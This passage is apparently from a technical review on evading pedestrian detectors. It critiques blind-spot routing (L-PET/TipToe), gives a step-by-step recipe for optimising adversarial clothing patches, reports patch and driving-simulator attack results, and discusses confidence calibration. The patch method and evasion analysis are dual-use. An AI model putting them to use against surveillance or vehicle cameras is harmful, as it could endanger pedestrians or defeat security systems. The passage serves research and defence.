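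A better test would build the heatmap from one recording and score the route on another from a different day. Shams and colleagues had suitable recordings, including two of Shibuya Crossing in daytime. With Faster R-CNN, the average maximum confidence along L-PET's routes was 0.73 in one of these and 0.89 in the other. Some of that gap may come from different random start and end points, but it suggests that even two daytime maps of the same crossing can differ by more than L-PET's average benefit.

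The most convincing test would be to have volunteers walk the direct route and the L-PET route, say 50 times each, and to count the crossings on which the detector drew at least one box above the threshold.

Fixed cameras may also have few weaknesses that a walker could exploit. *AdvSerial*, a 2026 study of detectors mounted on roadside or building infrastructure, filmed people in ordinary clothes standing, turning, walking, running and sneaking. With a threshold of 0.5, a small YOLOv5 model detected them close to 100 per cent of the time in every posture, at an average confidence of about 0.91. The study tested postures rather than routes, so it doesn't rule out weak spots further from the camera.

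### From pixels to pavement

L-PET finds a path through an image, which may not be a path a person can walk on the ground. The heatmap also has values on the shop windows and lamp posts behind passers-by, so L-PET can run a route along them. L-PET can't use spots where the detector missed everyone, because they have no heatmap value, even though they would be the best places to hide.

The path is also one pixel wide, but the detector scores the whole person. Someone whose feet are on a low-scoring pixel may have their head and chest over high-scoring ones. A more realistic method would draw a box of the right size above each possible foot position and look up the scores of people in similar boxes.

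Perspective distorts the mean scores too. If a level camera is 5 metres above flat ground and its lens makes a person 340 pixels tall at 5 metres, the ground between 10 and 20 metres away takes up about 250 rows of pixels, and the ground between 50 and 60 metres away takes up about 17. A person takes the same time to walk either stretch, but a mean over pixel steps gives the nearer one about 15 times the weight. The mean score of a route is therefore a poor guide to the average score over the time someone spends walking it.

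A detour that cuts diagonally across the normal flow may also turn the walker towards the camera and raise their detection score. A detour may lead through traffic or require crossing on red, and anyone watching the video stream would notice that sooner than they would notice a laser.

### Every extra frame is another chance

L-PET doesn't penalise longer routes. It ranks a ten-second route and a two-minute route equally if they have the same peak, although the longer one gives the detector many more frames.

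If the chance of detection is *p* in each frame and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one detection in *n* frames is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 10 per cent chance per frame and 30 frames, this is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. Thirty frames are one second of ordinary video. Shams and colleagues used one frame every two seconds for their maps, and at that rate 30 frames take a minute.

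By the same formula, a detour can make detection more likely. If a direct crossing takes ten frames, with a 10 per cent chance of detection in each, the person is detected 65 per cent of the time. If a detour halves the chance per frame but takes 30 frames, the person is detected 79 per cent of the time.

Real frames aren't independent, though. The person wears the same coat, stands against much the same background and has barely moved since the last frame, so a detector that misses them once will probably miss them again. The side-on clips in which YOLOv3 produced no usable box for a whole minute are an extreme example. If each frame had an independent 10 per cent chance of detection, a run of even 100 misses would happen only about three times in 100,000. The position and light in those clips probably determined the result for the entire minute.

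If all 30 frames gave the same result, the chance of detection would stay at 10 per cent. If they fell into three groups of ten, where frames within a group gave the same result and the groups were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. The true figure for a walker is between 10 and 96 per cent, but nobody has measured it. It is likely to be higher for someone walking than for someone standing still, because the background changes, the legs open and close with every step, and detectors find people more easily in mid-stride.

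Whether a walker counts as detected also depends on the system. An alarm that responds to any single box will go off after one high-scoring frame. If it requires several boxes in a row, to avoid false alarms, a walker can score high occasionally without setting it off. A tracker like the one by Zhang and colleagues makes a single high score riskier for the walker, because it can start a track on that box and then continue it with boxes that would normally score too low to keep.

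### Attack or privacy tool?

Jacob Shams first presented the method, under the name TipToe, at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024. The talk's abstract, *Securing CCTV Cameras Against Blind Spots* (2024), describes TipToe as an evasion attack that a malicious actor could use. The January 2025 paper instead describes the person following the route as a pedestrian with privacy concerns.

The reported effects are also smaller in the paper than in the earlier talk. According to the talk's abstract, TipToe lowers YOLOv3's maximum confidence by 0.10 and its mean confidence by 0.16 at Shibuya Crossing. The paper's figures for the same detector and place work out at 0.06 and 0.04 compared with direct routes, or 0.03 and 0.08 compared with random ones. It isn't clear what changed between the two, but the paper is the better source because it gives results for each recording.

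The privacy argument has some force, because people rarely get to consent to street cameras, and avoiding a detector can keep them out of automatic counts and movement records. It may also keep them out of later processing that relies on detecting a person first, such as a search for everyone in a red jacket. However, L-PET doesn't prevent the harms the paper names, which are streaming without consent and leaks from unsecured servers, because the camera still records the walker. Viewers of the stream can see them, and anyone who obtains the file can run a different detector on it years later.

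The paper also proposes a countermeasure, L-BAT, which raises the detector's confidence scores in areas where they are low. This makes sense if the walker is an intruder, but it is odd to propose it alongside a privacy tool, since it would remove the protection L-PET is supposed to give.

Choosing the route with the lowest peak confidence suits the security framing better than the privacy framing. A single detection may be enough to stop an intruder, so the worst point on the route matters most. Someone who wants privacy may care more about how much of their walk the system can follow. With a threshold of 0.5, that person would be better off on route B, where the detector finds them once, than on route A, where it finds them throughout.

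There is still no evidence that the malicious actors the talk warns about could succeed. An intruder would have to guess the detector and its threshold, and a guard watching the screen would still see the intruder. The search is probably more immediately useful for defence. A site owner knows the detector, the threshold and which parts of the image are walkable, so they can run the same search on their own cameras and have someone walk the route where detection is weakest to check it.

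### Earlier work on routes past sensors and cameras

Defenders had this use in mind when the idea first appeared in research on sensor networks, which Shams and colleagues do not cite. In *Coverage Problems in Wireless Ad-hoc Sensor Networks* (2001), Meguerdichian, Koushanfar and colleagues asked how far an intruder could stay from every sensor while crossing a field. They called the best route the maximal breach path. It makes the intruder's closest approach to a sensor as distant as possible, just as L-PET makes the highest confidence score as low as possible.

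Their method first draws the lines midway between neighbouring sensors, known as a Voronoi diagram. An intruder who leaves these lines gets closer to at least one sensor, so the program only searches routes along them. It labels each line segment with its smallest distance to a sensor. It then picks a trial distance, drops every segment that comes closer to a sensor than that, and checks whether a route remains. If one does, it tries a larger distance, and if not, a smaller one, until it has narrowed down the largest distance that still leaves a route.

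Suppose the only way through a field leads between two sensors 10 metres apart. An intruder must come within 5 metres of one of them. A third sensor halfway between them cuts this breach distance to 2.5 metres. Meguerdichian and colleagues proposed using the breach distance to find weak points and to check whether new sensors would improve the worst case.

Pedestrian detectors' scores do not always fall with distance. At night, Faster R-CNN's average score was higher at 10 metres than at 2.5. L-PET measures the scores in the actual scene, which improves on methods that assume sensing always gets weaker with distance.

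L-PET does not penalise time spent in view, which sensor researchers began doing early on. *Exposure in wireless Ad-Hoc sensor networks* (Meguerdichian, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2001) took up the idea of exposure. *Approximation Algorithms for Computing Minimum Exposure Paths in a Sensor Field* (Djidjev, 2010) defines the exposure of a path as the strength of the signal that the sensors receive, added up along its length. If confidence scores stand in for signal strength, route A has an exposure of 1.8 and route B has 1.5, so B is the better route by this measure. A detour of ten steps at 0.2 each would total 2.0, which is worse than both, although it has the lowest peak and the lowest mean of the three.

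L-PET could take time into account with a small change. If the walker knew the chance of detection *p* at each step, they could give the step a weight of −ln(1 − *p*) and run the ordinary version of Dijkstra's algorithm. The route with the lowest total weight would then have the lowest chance of any detection, if the steps are independent. However, a heatmap gives the average scores of detected people, not the chances of detection.

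A simpler approach is to stay out of the cameras' sight. In 2001 the Institute for Applied Autonomy, a group of activists and artists, launched iSee, a web map that suggested walking routes through Manhattan past as few surveillance cameras as possible. Users needed neither footage nor knowledge of any detector. A route that stays out of view of every camera on the map also protects the walker from human viewers and leaked recordings, as long as the map isn't missing any along the way.

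## Do printed patterns hide people better when they are distant or partly hidden?

L-PET's walker relies only on their route to avoid detection, while an adversarial patch is a printed pattern meant to lower the wearer's detection score wherever they walk. Wearing a patch on an L-PET route could combine the two effects, because a person whose score is already low needs only a small further drop to fall below the detection threshold. However, the distance and obstacles that lower the score also make the patch harder for the camera to see. In physical tests at up to 9 metres, patches mostly became less effective as the distance grew. Those tests did not hide part of the wearer or use a mapped blind spot, so the evidence for partly hidden people is only indirect.

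### How to optimise a patch

In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed a printed board that a person holds in front of their body to evade a detector. Wu, Lim and colleagues extended the idea to clothing in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, first released the same year. Most later methods keep the procedure of Thys and colleagues. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, apply it to the detector YOLOv2. Leaving out their own addition, the steps are:

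1. Start with a square of random colours.
2. Change its size, rotation, brightness and contrast at random, and add some random noise.
3. Paste the result onto the people in a set of photographs.
4. Run the detector and take the highest score among its candidate boxes in each photograph.
5. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect that score, and shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it.
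6. Repeat with new photographs and new random changes until the score stops falling.

Step 4 uses the highest score because a person stays detected as long as one box remains. If the candidates score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, lowering the 0.7 won't hide the person while the 0.9 is still there. Step 5 requires the detector's learned parameters, so this is a white-box attack.

The random changes in step 2 stop the patch from depending on one exact view. The program lowers the detector's average score over many sizes, angles and light levels, a technique called expectation over transformation. The patch may not work in conditions outside the sampled range, such as when a person is much further away than any in the photographs.

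Two penalties keep the pattern printable. Total variation penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which printers and cameras reproduce badly. For each pixel, the program takes the differences from the neighbour below and the neighbour to the right, and adds the square root of the sum of their squares. Differences of 0.3 and 0.4 add 0.5. The non-printability score penalises colours that the printer can't produce. Bagley and colleagues showed their patches on a screen, so they dropped this score and minimised

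L = L_obj + 2.5 × L_TV,

where L_obj is the highest score and L_TV is the total variation.

On INRIA, a standard set of photographs of people, a patch made by the method of Thys and colleagues cut YOLOv2's average precision from 100 to 25. A patch of random noise only cut it to 92, so most of the effect came from the optimised pattern. The optimised patch left Faster R-CNN at 73 and the largest YOLOv5 model at 81. Bagley and colleagues also tested their own patches physically on detectors other than YOLOv2, but the results were too weak to report. An attacker who guesses the wrong detector therefore loses much of the benefit, as with L-PET.

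### Attacking boxes as well as scores

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that lowering scores alone is not enough, because the parts of the detector that place boxes and remove duplicates can make up for it. Their method, TriPatch, minimises a weighted sum of three attack terms:

- the mean score of the "person" boxes above a cut-off
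- the overlap between each of these boxes and the person's true box, multiplied by the box's score
- the overlap between pairs of high-scoring boxes, multiplied by both scores

A fourth term controls the look of the patch. It keeps the average brightness near the middle of the range, requires some variation in colour and penalises sharp edges.

The third attack term is meant to make duplicate removal delete more boxes, but the formula seems to do the opposite. For two boxes with scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, the penalty is ln(1 + e^(IoU − 0.5)) × *s*₁ × *s*₂. With scores of 0.8 and 0.7, it is 0.45 at an IoU of 0.7 and 0.33 at an IoU of 0.3, so the program can reduce the penalty by pulling the boxes apart. Duplicate removal with an IoU limit of 0.5 would then keep both boxes instead of deleting one. The program can also reduce the penalty by lowering the scores, which helps hide the person, but the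 first term already rewards that.

TriPatch nevertheless gets very low average precision on INRIA when the program optimises the patch on the detector under attack:

| Detector | Method of Thys and colleagues | TriPatch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| YOLOv5 | 13.4 | 6.2 |
| YOLOv9 | 15.8 | 7.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.4 | 28.4 |

Yan and colleagues describe their attacker as black-box, but these figures are for an attacker who can optimise patches on the target detector. They also come from patches pasted into photographs digitally.

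In a physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 cm square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, with 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. The attack was stronger at 1 and 1.5 metres than at 0.5. Yan and colleagues call 1.5 metres far range for surveillance, but a street camera mounted several metres up is never that close to anyone, so the test gives little evidence about people in the distant parts of a street scene.

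### A smaller margin but fewer pixels

With a detection threshold of 0.5, a printed pattern has to lower a person's score by about 0.45 to hide them if they score 0.95. If they score 0.58, it only has to lower the score by about 0.08, less than a fifth as much.

The real advantage may be larger, because detectors in the YOLO family first calculate an unbounded number and then convert it to a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, a score *s* comes from the number ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which is 2.94 for a score of 0.95, 0.32 for 0.58 and 0 for 0.5. A patch has to shift this number to zero, so it needs only about a ninth of the shift for the person at 0.58 that it needs for the person at 0.95.

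But distance makes the patch less effective, because it covers fewer pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the width of a 40 cm patch in the image is 400 pixels divided by its distance in metres. The table also gives its width after the software shrinks the frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide.

| Distance | Width in the frame | Pixels covered | Width after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 160 | 25,600 | 53 |
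| 10 m | 40 | 1,600 | 13 |
| 40 m | 10 | 100 | 3 |

As a person gets farther from the camera, the patch and the body shrink at the same rate, so the patch still covers the same share of the body but loses detail. At 40 metres, the reduced image has about ten pixels for a pattern that the program tuned colour by colour.

Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the patch weakens as it shrinks in the image. Suppose a patch is just strong enough to hide someone who scores 0.95 at 2.5 metres, and the same person scores 0.58 at 10 metres. To hide them at 10 metres, the patch needs to keep 11 per cent of its original effect. If the effect is proportional to the patch's width in pixels, 25 per cent remains and the person is hidden. If it is proportional to the number of pixels, 6 per cent remains and the person is detected. At 40 metres, with the score still at 0.58, only 6 per cent remains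 even if the effect is proportional to width, so the person is detected.

Neither rule comes from measurements, but one digital result suggests that a patch needs a fair amount of detail. Bagley and colleagues divided their patches into single-colour blocks, because large blocks survive shrinking better than fine texture. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 blocks had little effect. A square grid of 1,000 equal blocks has about 32 along each side, and in the example frame a 40 cm patch is 32 pixels wide at 12.5 metres. Beyond that distance, the frame has too few pixels to record that many blocks. This limit is rough because the blocks have irregular shapes and the patches appeared on people of many sizes.

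### Tests at different distances, angles and light levels

The same team ran the most careful physical test of distance. They mounted a screen on life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting, so they could change the patch without changing the pose, clothing or position. They filmed the cut-outs from 2 to 9 metres away and averaged the highest detection score in each frame. For comparison, they filmed a black screen and a screen with random noise.

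As the camera moved back, the cut-outs without a trained patch generally scored lower, and the trained patches generally reduced the score less. There were exceptions, with large spikes at some distances, which the team attributes to other factors such as the lighting and the camera. The results are average scores, not counts of how often a cut-out fell below a threshold, so they don't show which effect is stronger for a particular system.

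The patches also hid real people less well than the laboratory results might suggest. When volunteers moved, turned or stretched their limbs, the detector still found them in most of the positions Bagley and colleagues show.

A second experiment, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), shows a clearer trend. The researchers photographed 30 types of patch at 3, 6 and 9 metres, and average precision for people rose from 60 to 85 per cent as the distance increased. The detector did better on patch wearers further away, so over this range the loss of detail outweighed any fall in the margin. However, the figures come from a comparison of defences, so some of the improvement may be due to the defences. The evidence is also thin, because only 18 frames per type of patch (540 in total) cover three distances, five light levels and angles from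 −90° to 90°.

Attacks on thermal cameras, which need a different kind of patch, show a similar decline with distance. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023), the attack's success rate fell to 77 per cent when the camera moved from 4 metres away to 6.

All of these distances are short for a street camera. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, studied longer ones and found that earlier patterns generally do poorly at medium to long range. They blame the optimisation as well as the distance, because programs optimise a digitally shrunken patch, which doesn't look like a printed one seen from far away. Changes that help at short range can also hurt at long range. Their method simulates how the air and the camera alter a distant pattern, then uses the pattern's broad shapes for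 long distances and its fine texture for short ones. They report that the resulting patterns worked in physical tests against several detectors, including YOLOv5 and Mask R-CNN. A patch that fails at 30 metres may therefore be poorly designed, and distance alone may not protect a city's cameras.

A patch also hides its wearer better when it faces the camera. Zheng, Sun and colleagues found that the detector's average precision was 30 to 50 per cent lower when the patch was within about 30° of facing the camera than at other angles. A flat patch 40 cm wide appears 35 cm wide at 30° and 20 cm wide at 60°, and at 90° it disappears. This makes it harder to combine a patch with a pose that the detector already handles poorly. In the tests by Shams and colleagues, most of Faster R-CNN's loss of confidence at night came from side-on positions, where a patch on the chest is hidden from the camera.

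A pattern that covers the whole garment would still be visible from the side. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, made clothes with such a pattern, and the clothes significantly reduced the performance of several detectors.

Poor light may help the attacker more than distance does, because it lowers the detector's confidence score without shrinking the patch in the image. In the photographs by Zheng, Sun and colleagues, patches worked better in dim light than in bright light. Part of that difference may be because darkness makes people harder to detect even without a patch. At some point it must become too dark for the camera to record the pattern.

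### When average precision falls but nobody disappears

Most of these results use average precision, which can make a patch look more effective than it is. Suppose a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the patch makes the detector draw a box around only the top 90 pixels. The IoU is 0.45, below the usual threshold of 0.5, so average precision counts the person as missed and the box as a false positive. But the detector still reported someone at that spot, which is enough to set off an alarm or make a car brake.

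The same happens when a patch splits one box into several smaller ones, for example one on the head and one on the legs. TriPatch's penalty on overlapping boxes may encourage this splitting, so some of its very low scores could come from people the detector detected only in parts.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, propose a stricter measure, the practical attack success rate (PASR). PASR is the share of images in which at least one person is hidden. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches their true box, which is the box the detector drew before the patches were added.

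The team retested earlier patches and compared them with their own attack, P3A. P3A lowers the product of a box's score and its IoU with the largest person in the image. It also adds wide borders to some training photographs so that people take up less of the frame, which prepares the patch for high-resolution driving images. The table gives results for patches optimised on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight image sets. It includes an adversarial T-shirt from 2020 and T-SEA, a 2023 method designed to work on detectors it was not optimised on.

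| Patch | Average precision | PASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5 | 23.1 |
| Thys and colleagues | 74.7 | 31.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | 72.2 | 34.1 |
| Adversarial T-shirt | 62.9 | 44.9 |
| T-SEA | 53.4 | 26.0 |
| P3A | 27.0 | 47.5 |

T-SEA lowers average precision by 29 points more than random noise does, but it makes someone disappear in only 3 per cent more of the images. The T-shirt lowers average precision less than T-SEA does, but it hides people far more often. In more than half of the images, even P3A hides no one, although it lowers Faster R-CNN's average precision to 27.

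Under PASR, an image counts as a success if at least one person is hidden, so crowded images count as successes more easily. If each of five people has an independent 10 per cent chance of disappearing, at least one disappears in 41 per cent of images. PASR can also miss successes, because a hidden person counts as detected if a neighbour's box touches theirs. The comparison with random noise is therefore more informative than the raw percentage.

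Whether printed patterns hide distant people better depends on the measure used. INRIA and COCO consist of everyday photographs, while people in driving images usually take up much less of the frame. The next table gives results for patches optimised on YOLOv2, averaged over seven other detectors.

| Images | T-SEA: average precision | PASR | P3A: average precision | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 31.6 | 24.5 | 21.0 | 27.5 |
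| COCO | 35.8 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 32.0 |
| Seven driving sets | 52.2 | 35.9 | 37.4 | 47.7 |

Both attacks are weaker on the driving images when measured by average precision, but stronger when measured by PASR. Cao and colleagues expected the weaker result, because patches tend to lose effect when pedestrians are small. The margin effect may explain the stronger one. A patch on a large, nearby person may leave a misplaced box or a fragment, whereas the detector may miss a small person entirely if their score is close to the threshold.

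There are two reasons not to rely on this result. The driving images may contain more people, which would automatically raise PASR. The software also pasted the patches in digitally, so they lacked much of the blur and colour loss that distance causes in a real patch. The physical tests include these losses, so they are better evidence about a person wearing a patch, and their results mostly suggest the opposite.

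### If an obstacle hides part of the person

How well a patch hides a partly hidden person depends largely on which part of the body is hidden. A parked car or a low wall covers the legs but not a patch on the chest. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed people more often when lower-body joints were hidden than when upper-body joints or the head were. The attack may therefore work best for someone standing behind a parked car with a patch on their chest, because the detector's confidence is already low and the whole patch is still visible.

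A pole is less helpful to the wearer, because one that is 15 cm wide and directly in front of them covers more than a third of a 40 cm patch. It is unclear how well the rest would work. P3A's training includes patch cutout, a step borrowed from T-SEA that blanks out part of the patch at random. This should make the patch less dependent on any one area, but the step is meant to help the patch work on other detectors, and Cao and colleagues did not test the patch behind real obstacles.

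A pattern may not need to be adversarial to hide someone whose score is already low. Patches of random noise hid at least one person in 16 to 23 per cent of images, depending on the detector. Cao and colleagues don't analyse which people these were, but people just above the detection threshold are the most likely, since covering part of the chest could lower their scores by the few hundredths needed to fall below it. Someone close to the camera has a wider margin above the threshold. In the same team's video test, a person holding a blank sheet of paper still scored above 0.9.

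An intruder could also hide behind an umbrella, a large box or a shop sign, but none of these patch studies tests such an attack. The occlusion results of Gilroy and colleagues suggest that the object would have to cover more than half of the body before most detectors did markedly worse. The attack would need no optimisation or knowledge of the detector, and the object would look less suspicious than a brightly patterned board.

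These studies also don't place patches at weak spots on a confidence heatmap, and Shams and colleagues tested routes without patches. A useful experiment would compare two spots in one fixed camera's view, one with high average confidence scores and one with low. Volunteers would stand or walk at each spot in a plain shirt, one with random noise and one with an optimised pattern, while the team counted how often the detector missed them. If switching from the plain shirt to the optimised one added more misses at the weak spot than at the strong one, the two methods would reinforce each other. Without the plain shirt, the team couldn't separate the patch's effect from that of the blind spot.

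### Does a missed pedestrian change what a car does?

Hiding a person from a detector matters to a vehicle only if the miss lasts long enough, and comes early enough, to affect the driving. Cao and colleagues filmed from inside a car that approached a standing person at about 7 km/h, starting 20 metres away. The person faced the car with an A4 print on their chest. They measured the longest unbroken run of frames without a detection:

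| Patch | Frames missed in a row | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 12 | 0.40 |
| T-SEA | 9 | 0.30 |
| P3A | 69 | 2.30 |

With P3A, the detector YOLOv4-tiny missed the person from about 4 metres away until the car reached them. The approach took about ten seconds, or 300 frames, and the detector's longest run of misses was 69 frames, so it must have found the person several times before the last 4 metres. The patch worked best when it was large in the image, which again fits the pixel-size effect better than the margin effect.

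The detector did not control the vehicle, so the results don't show whether a car would have hit the person. Not counting reaction time, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops within 0.3 metres from 7 km/h, but needs about 14 metres from 50 km/h. At 50 km/h, a patch that works only within 4 metres takes effect too late to matter, because the car should already be braking. At 7 km/h, a collision would require the car to ignore someone it had detected a few seconds earlier. The tracker by Zhang and colleagues keeps a lost track for 30 frames, which would bridge the gaps of 9 and 12 frames but not the gap of 69. Many vehicles also have radar or lidar, which a printed pattern isn't designed to fool.

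In *Driving into Danger* (2023), Tong Wang, Kuang and colleagues put a patch on a simulated pedestrian's clothing and made an automated driving program speed up and hit the person. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues object that the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car. This made the patch unrealistically large and steady in the camera's view.

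Their own experiment instead used pedestrians on the pavement to try to make a car stop for a stop sign that wasn't there. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia, optimised it on YOLOv5, and put it on the shirts of simulated pedestrians near a junction in CARLA, a driving simulator. The driving program, SimLingo, uses a language model to interpret the camera image. Either one pedestrian wore the whole pattern or two wore half each. The pedestrians either stood still or walked alongside the car at about its speed. Each set-up ran ten times, and a run counted as a success only if the car stopped completely because it had detected a stop sign.

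One pedestrian never stopped the car, whether standing or walking, and neither did two who stood still. Two who kept pace with the car did so in some runs:

| Pattern on two moving pedestrians | Both halves | Left half only | Right half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Plain camellia | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

With ordinary shirts, the car stopped in one run out of ten. Ten runs are too few to show that the optimisation helped. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance. That probability is 0.65 when the optimised pattern is compared with the plain flower, and 0.14 when it is compared with ordinary shirts. The difference between two moving pedestrians and one is more convincing, with a probability of 0.03.

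For moving pairs, the program reported pedestrians an average of 4.6 times per run with ordinary shirts, 1.6 times with the optimised pattern and 0.9 times with the plain flower. So the patterned shirts may also have partly hidden their wearers, but the flower did this at least as well without any optimisation.

The experiment suggests that a patch affects a car's camera system more when it is larger and stays in view longer. A single pedestrian did stop the car once the team had enlarged the figure until its patch was as big as a real stop sign. A car passes a standing pedestrian quickly, whereas a walking pair stays in view and can repeatedly trigger the program to slow the car. A patch meant to hide someone from a moving car would probably also have to keep working over time, since missing the person in a few frames has little effect if the next frames show them clearly.

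The effect of the pedestrians' spacing is less certain. The left pedestrian walked slightly behind the right one so that, from the camera's position, the two halves of the pattern lined up as one larger picture. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that the pair could switch the attack off by moving apart, but they did not test different gaps. The car also stopped in two or three runs out of ten when only one pedestrian wore half a pattern, so at least some of the stops did not depend on the halves lining up.

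## What does a confidence score tell you in a blind spot?

A detector may give a person's box a confidence score of only 0.3 because the person is far away, partly hidden by a lamp post, or wearing a shirt printed with a pattern that disrupts detection. Raw scores often don't match how often the boxes are right, although an operator can correct them using labelled footage. Even a corrected score doesn't show why a detection is weak, and if the detector doesn't draw a box around a person, there is no score to correct.

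### How training produces the score

Detectors learn from images in which annotators have drawn boxes around people. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) describes the usual method. The detector divides the image into cells and scores how likely each cell is to belong to an object. Training adjusts the detector to reduce a penalty called binary cross-entropy. For a score *s*, the penalty is −ln(*s*) if the cell belongs to a person and −ln(1 − *s*) if it is background. A score of 0.9 therefore gives a penalty of 0.11 for a person and 2.30 for background.

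In theory, this penalty should make the scores probabilities. If 70 out of 100 similar-looking cells belong to people, the average penalty is −0.7 ln(*s*) − 0.3 ln(1 − *s*), which is lowest when *s* is 0.7. But a large network can nearly memorise its training images, and on those images it can reduce the penalty further by moving scores towards 0 or 1. Riedlinger and colleagues note that models often give extremely high or low probabilities and tend towards overconfidence. They also object that the penalty treats neighbouring cells as independent, although cells on the same person aren't.

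After scoring, duplicate removal favours high-scoring boxes, so the remaining boxes are not a typical sample. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that this kind of post-processing significantly affects how well scores match outcomes. In its Faster R-CNN example, the probabilities became too low for objects and too high for background.

Detectors differ in their training and post-processing, so a score of 0.5 from one isn't equivalent to 0.5 from another. When Shams and colleagues tested detectors on a person facing a low camera from 10 metres away in the afternoon, Faster R-CNN's average score was 1.0 and YOLOv3's was 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 would usually discard YOLOv3's boxes there, but you can't tell from these averages alone which detector's boxes are more often right.

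### Measuring calibration error

Calibration is the agreement between scores and the share of boxes that are correct. Under the definition that Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, use, 90 out of 100 boxes with a score of 0.9 should be correct. To measure the error, they sort the boxes into bins by score and compare each bin's mean score with its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is the weighted average of the gaps:

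D-ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean score_b − precision_b|,

where n_b is the number of boxes in bin b and N is the total number of boxes. If a quarter of all boxes fall in a bin with a mean score of 0.9 and a precision of 0.7, that bin adds 0.05 to the error.

The result depends on which boxes count as correct. On COCO photographs, Faster R-CNN's error was 0.19 when a correct box needed an overlap (IoU) of 0.6 and 0.32 when it needed 0.75, with the same boxes and scores. The same score can therefore be too low for an alarm, which needs only a rough position, and too high for a car that needs an accurate box to estimate distance.

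The simplest correction is histogram binning, which groups boxes by score and replaces each score with the precision of its group, measured on labelled images. If 70 per cent of the boxes that score around 0.9 are right, their score becomes 0.7. At an IoU of 0.6, this cut Faster R-CNN's error from 0.19 to 0.01.

### Two zones with the same score

A detector's calibration error (D-ECE) can be low overall but large in particular places. Suppose a street camera covers two zones, and the detector draws 100 boxes in each, all with a score of 0.6. In zone A, 40 of the boxes hold a person, and in zone B, 80 do. Since 120 of the 200 boxes are right, which matches the score of 0.6, the D-ECE is zero. Yet the score is 0.2 too high in zone A and 0.2 too low in zone B. If the operator groups the boxes by zone as well as by score, the D-ECE is 0.2.

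Correcting each zone separately would change the scores to 0.4 in zone A and 0.8 in zone B. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would discard every box in zone A, which removes 60 false alarms but also loses 40 people. Accurate scores can therefore make a system find fewer people in an area where the detector is weak, unless the operator also lowers the threshold. L-BAT, which rescales scores by the usual score at each location, would treat the two zones alike.

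The separate correction improves the order of the boxes. When every box scores 0.6, all the boxes tie, so a box with a person has a 50 per cent chance of outranking one without, counting each tie as half. The correction raises this to 71 per cent because it ranks boxes in zone B above those in zone A. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) also notes that corrections that use position or size can change how well the detector performs, unlike a correction based on the score alone.

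### How much position and size matter

Küppers and colleagues found errors of this kind in real detections. For the detector R-FCN, the calibration error on COCO was highest near the edges of the image. They then fitted corrections to 70 per cent of the images, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 20 times with different splits. All the corrections use histogram binning. In the table, "position" means they grouped boxes by score and the location of the box's centre, and "size" means they grouped them by score, width and height.

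| Detector and sorting | No correction | Score only | Score plus position or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, position | 0.189 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| SSD, position | 0.083 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| Faster R-CNN, size | 0.183 | 0.052 | 0.037 |
| SSD, size | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.065 |

Adding position to the score correction made little difference for either detector. Size mattered much more for SSD, where a correction based on the score alone barely helped. This supports the idea that small and large boxes with the same score can have very different chances of being right.

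The small effect of position in COCO photographs may not carry over to street cameras. The photographs show unrelated scenes, but the top left corner of a fixed camera's image always shows the same place, so position probably matters more there.

Some of the remaining error is also noise. Sorting by score and position gave 512 bins, many of which probably held few boxes. Even with perfect calibration, a bin of ten boxes that score 0.6 will be off by 0.12 on average by chance. A city that wants to calibrate its cameras by location has the same problem. To measure the precision in zone A to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, it would need about 370 labelled boxes, each of a different person or object, and these would take longest to collect in a blind spot.

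### Problems with published calibration figures

*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) criticises how most studies report calibration. Studies commonly calculate D-ECE only from boxes that score above 0.3, but average precision from up to 100 boxes per image, however low their scores. The two results therefore describe different sets of boxes. The cut-off also affects the ranking of detectors, since RS R-CNN has the worst D-ECE of the five compared with a cut-off of 0.3 and the best with a cut-off of 0.7. For blind spots, the cut-off is a serious problem because it excludes many of the weak boxes whose meaning is most in doubt.

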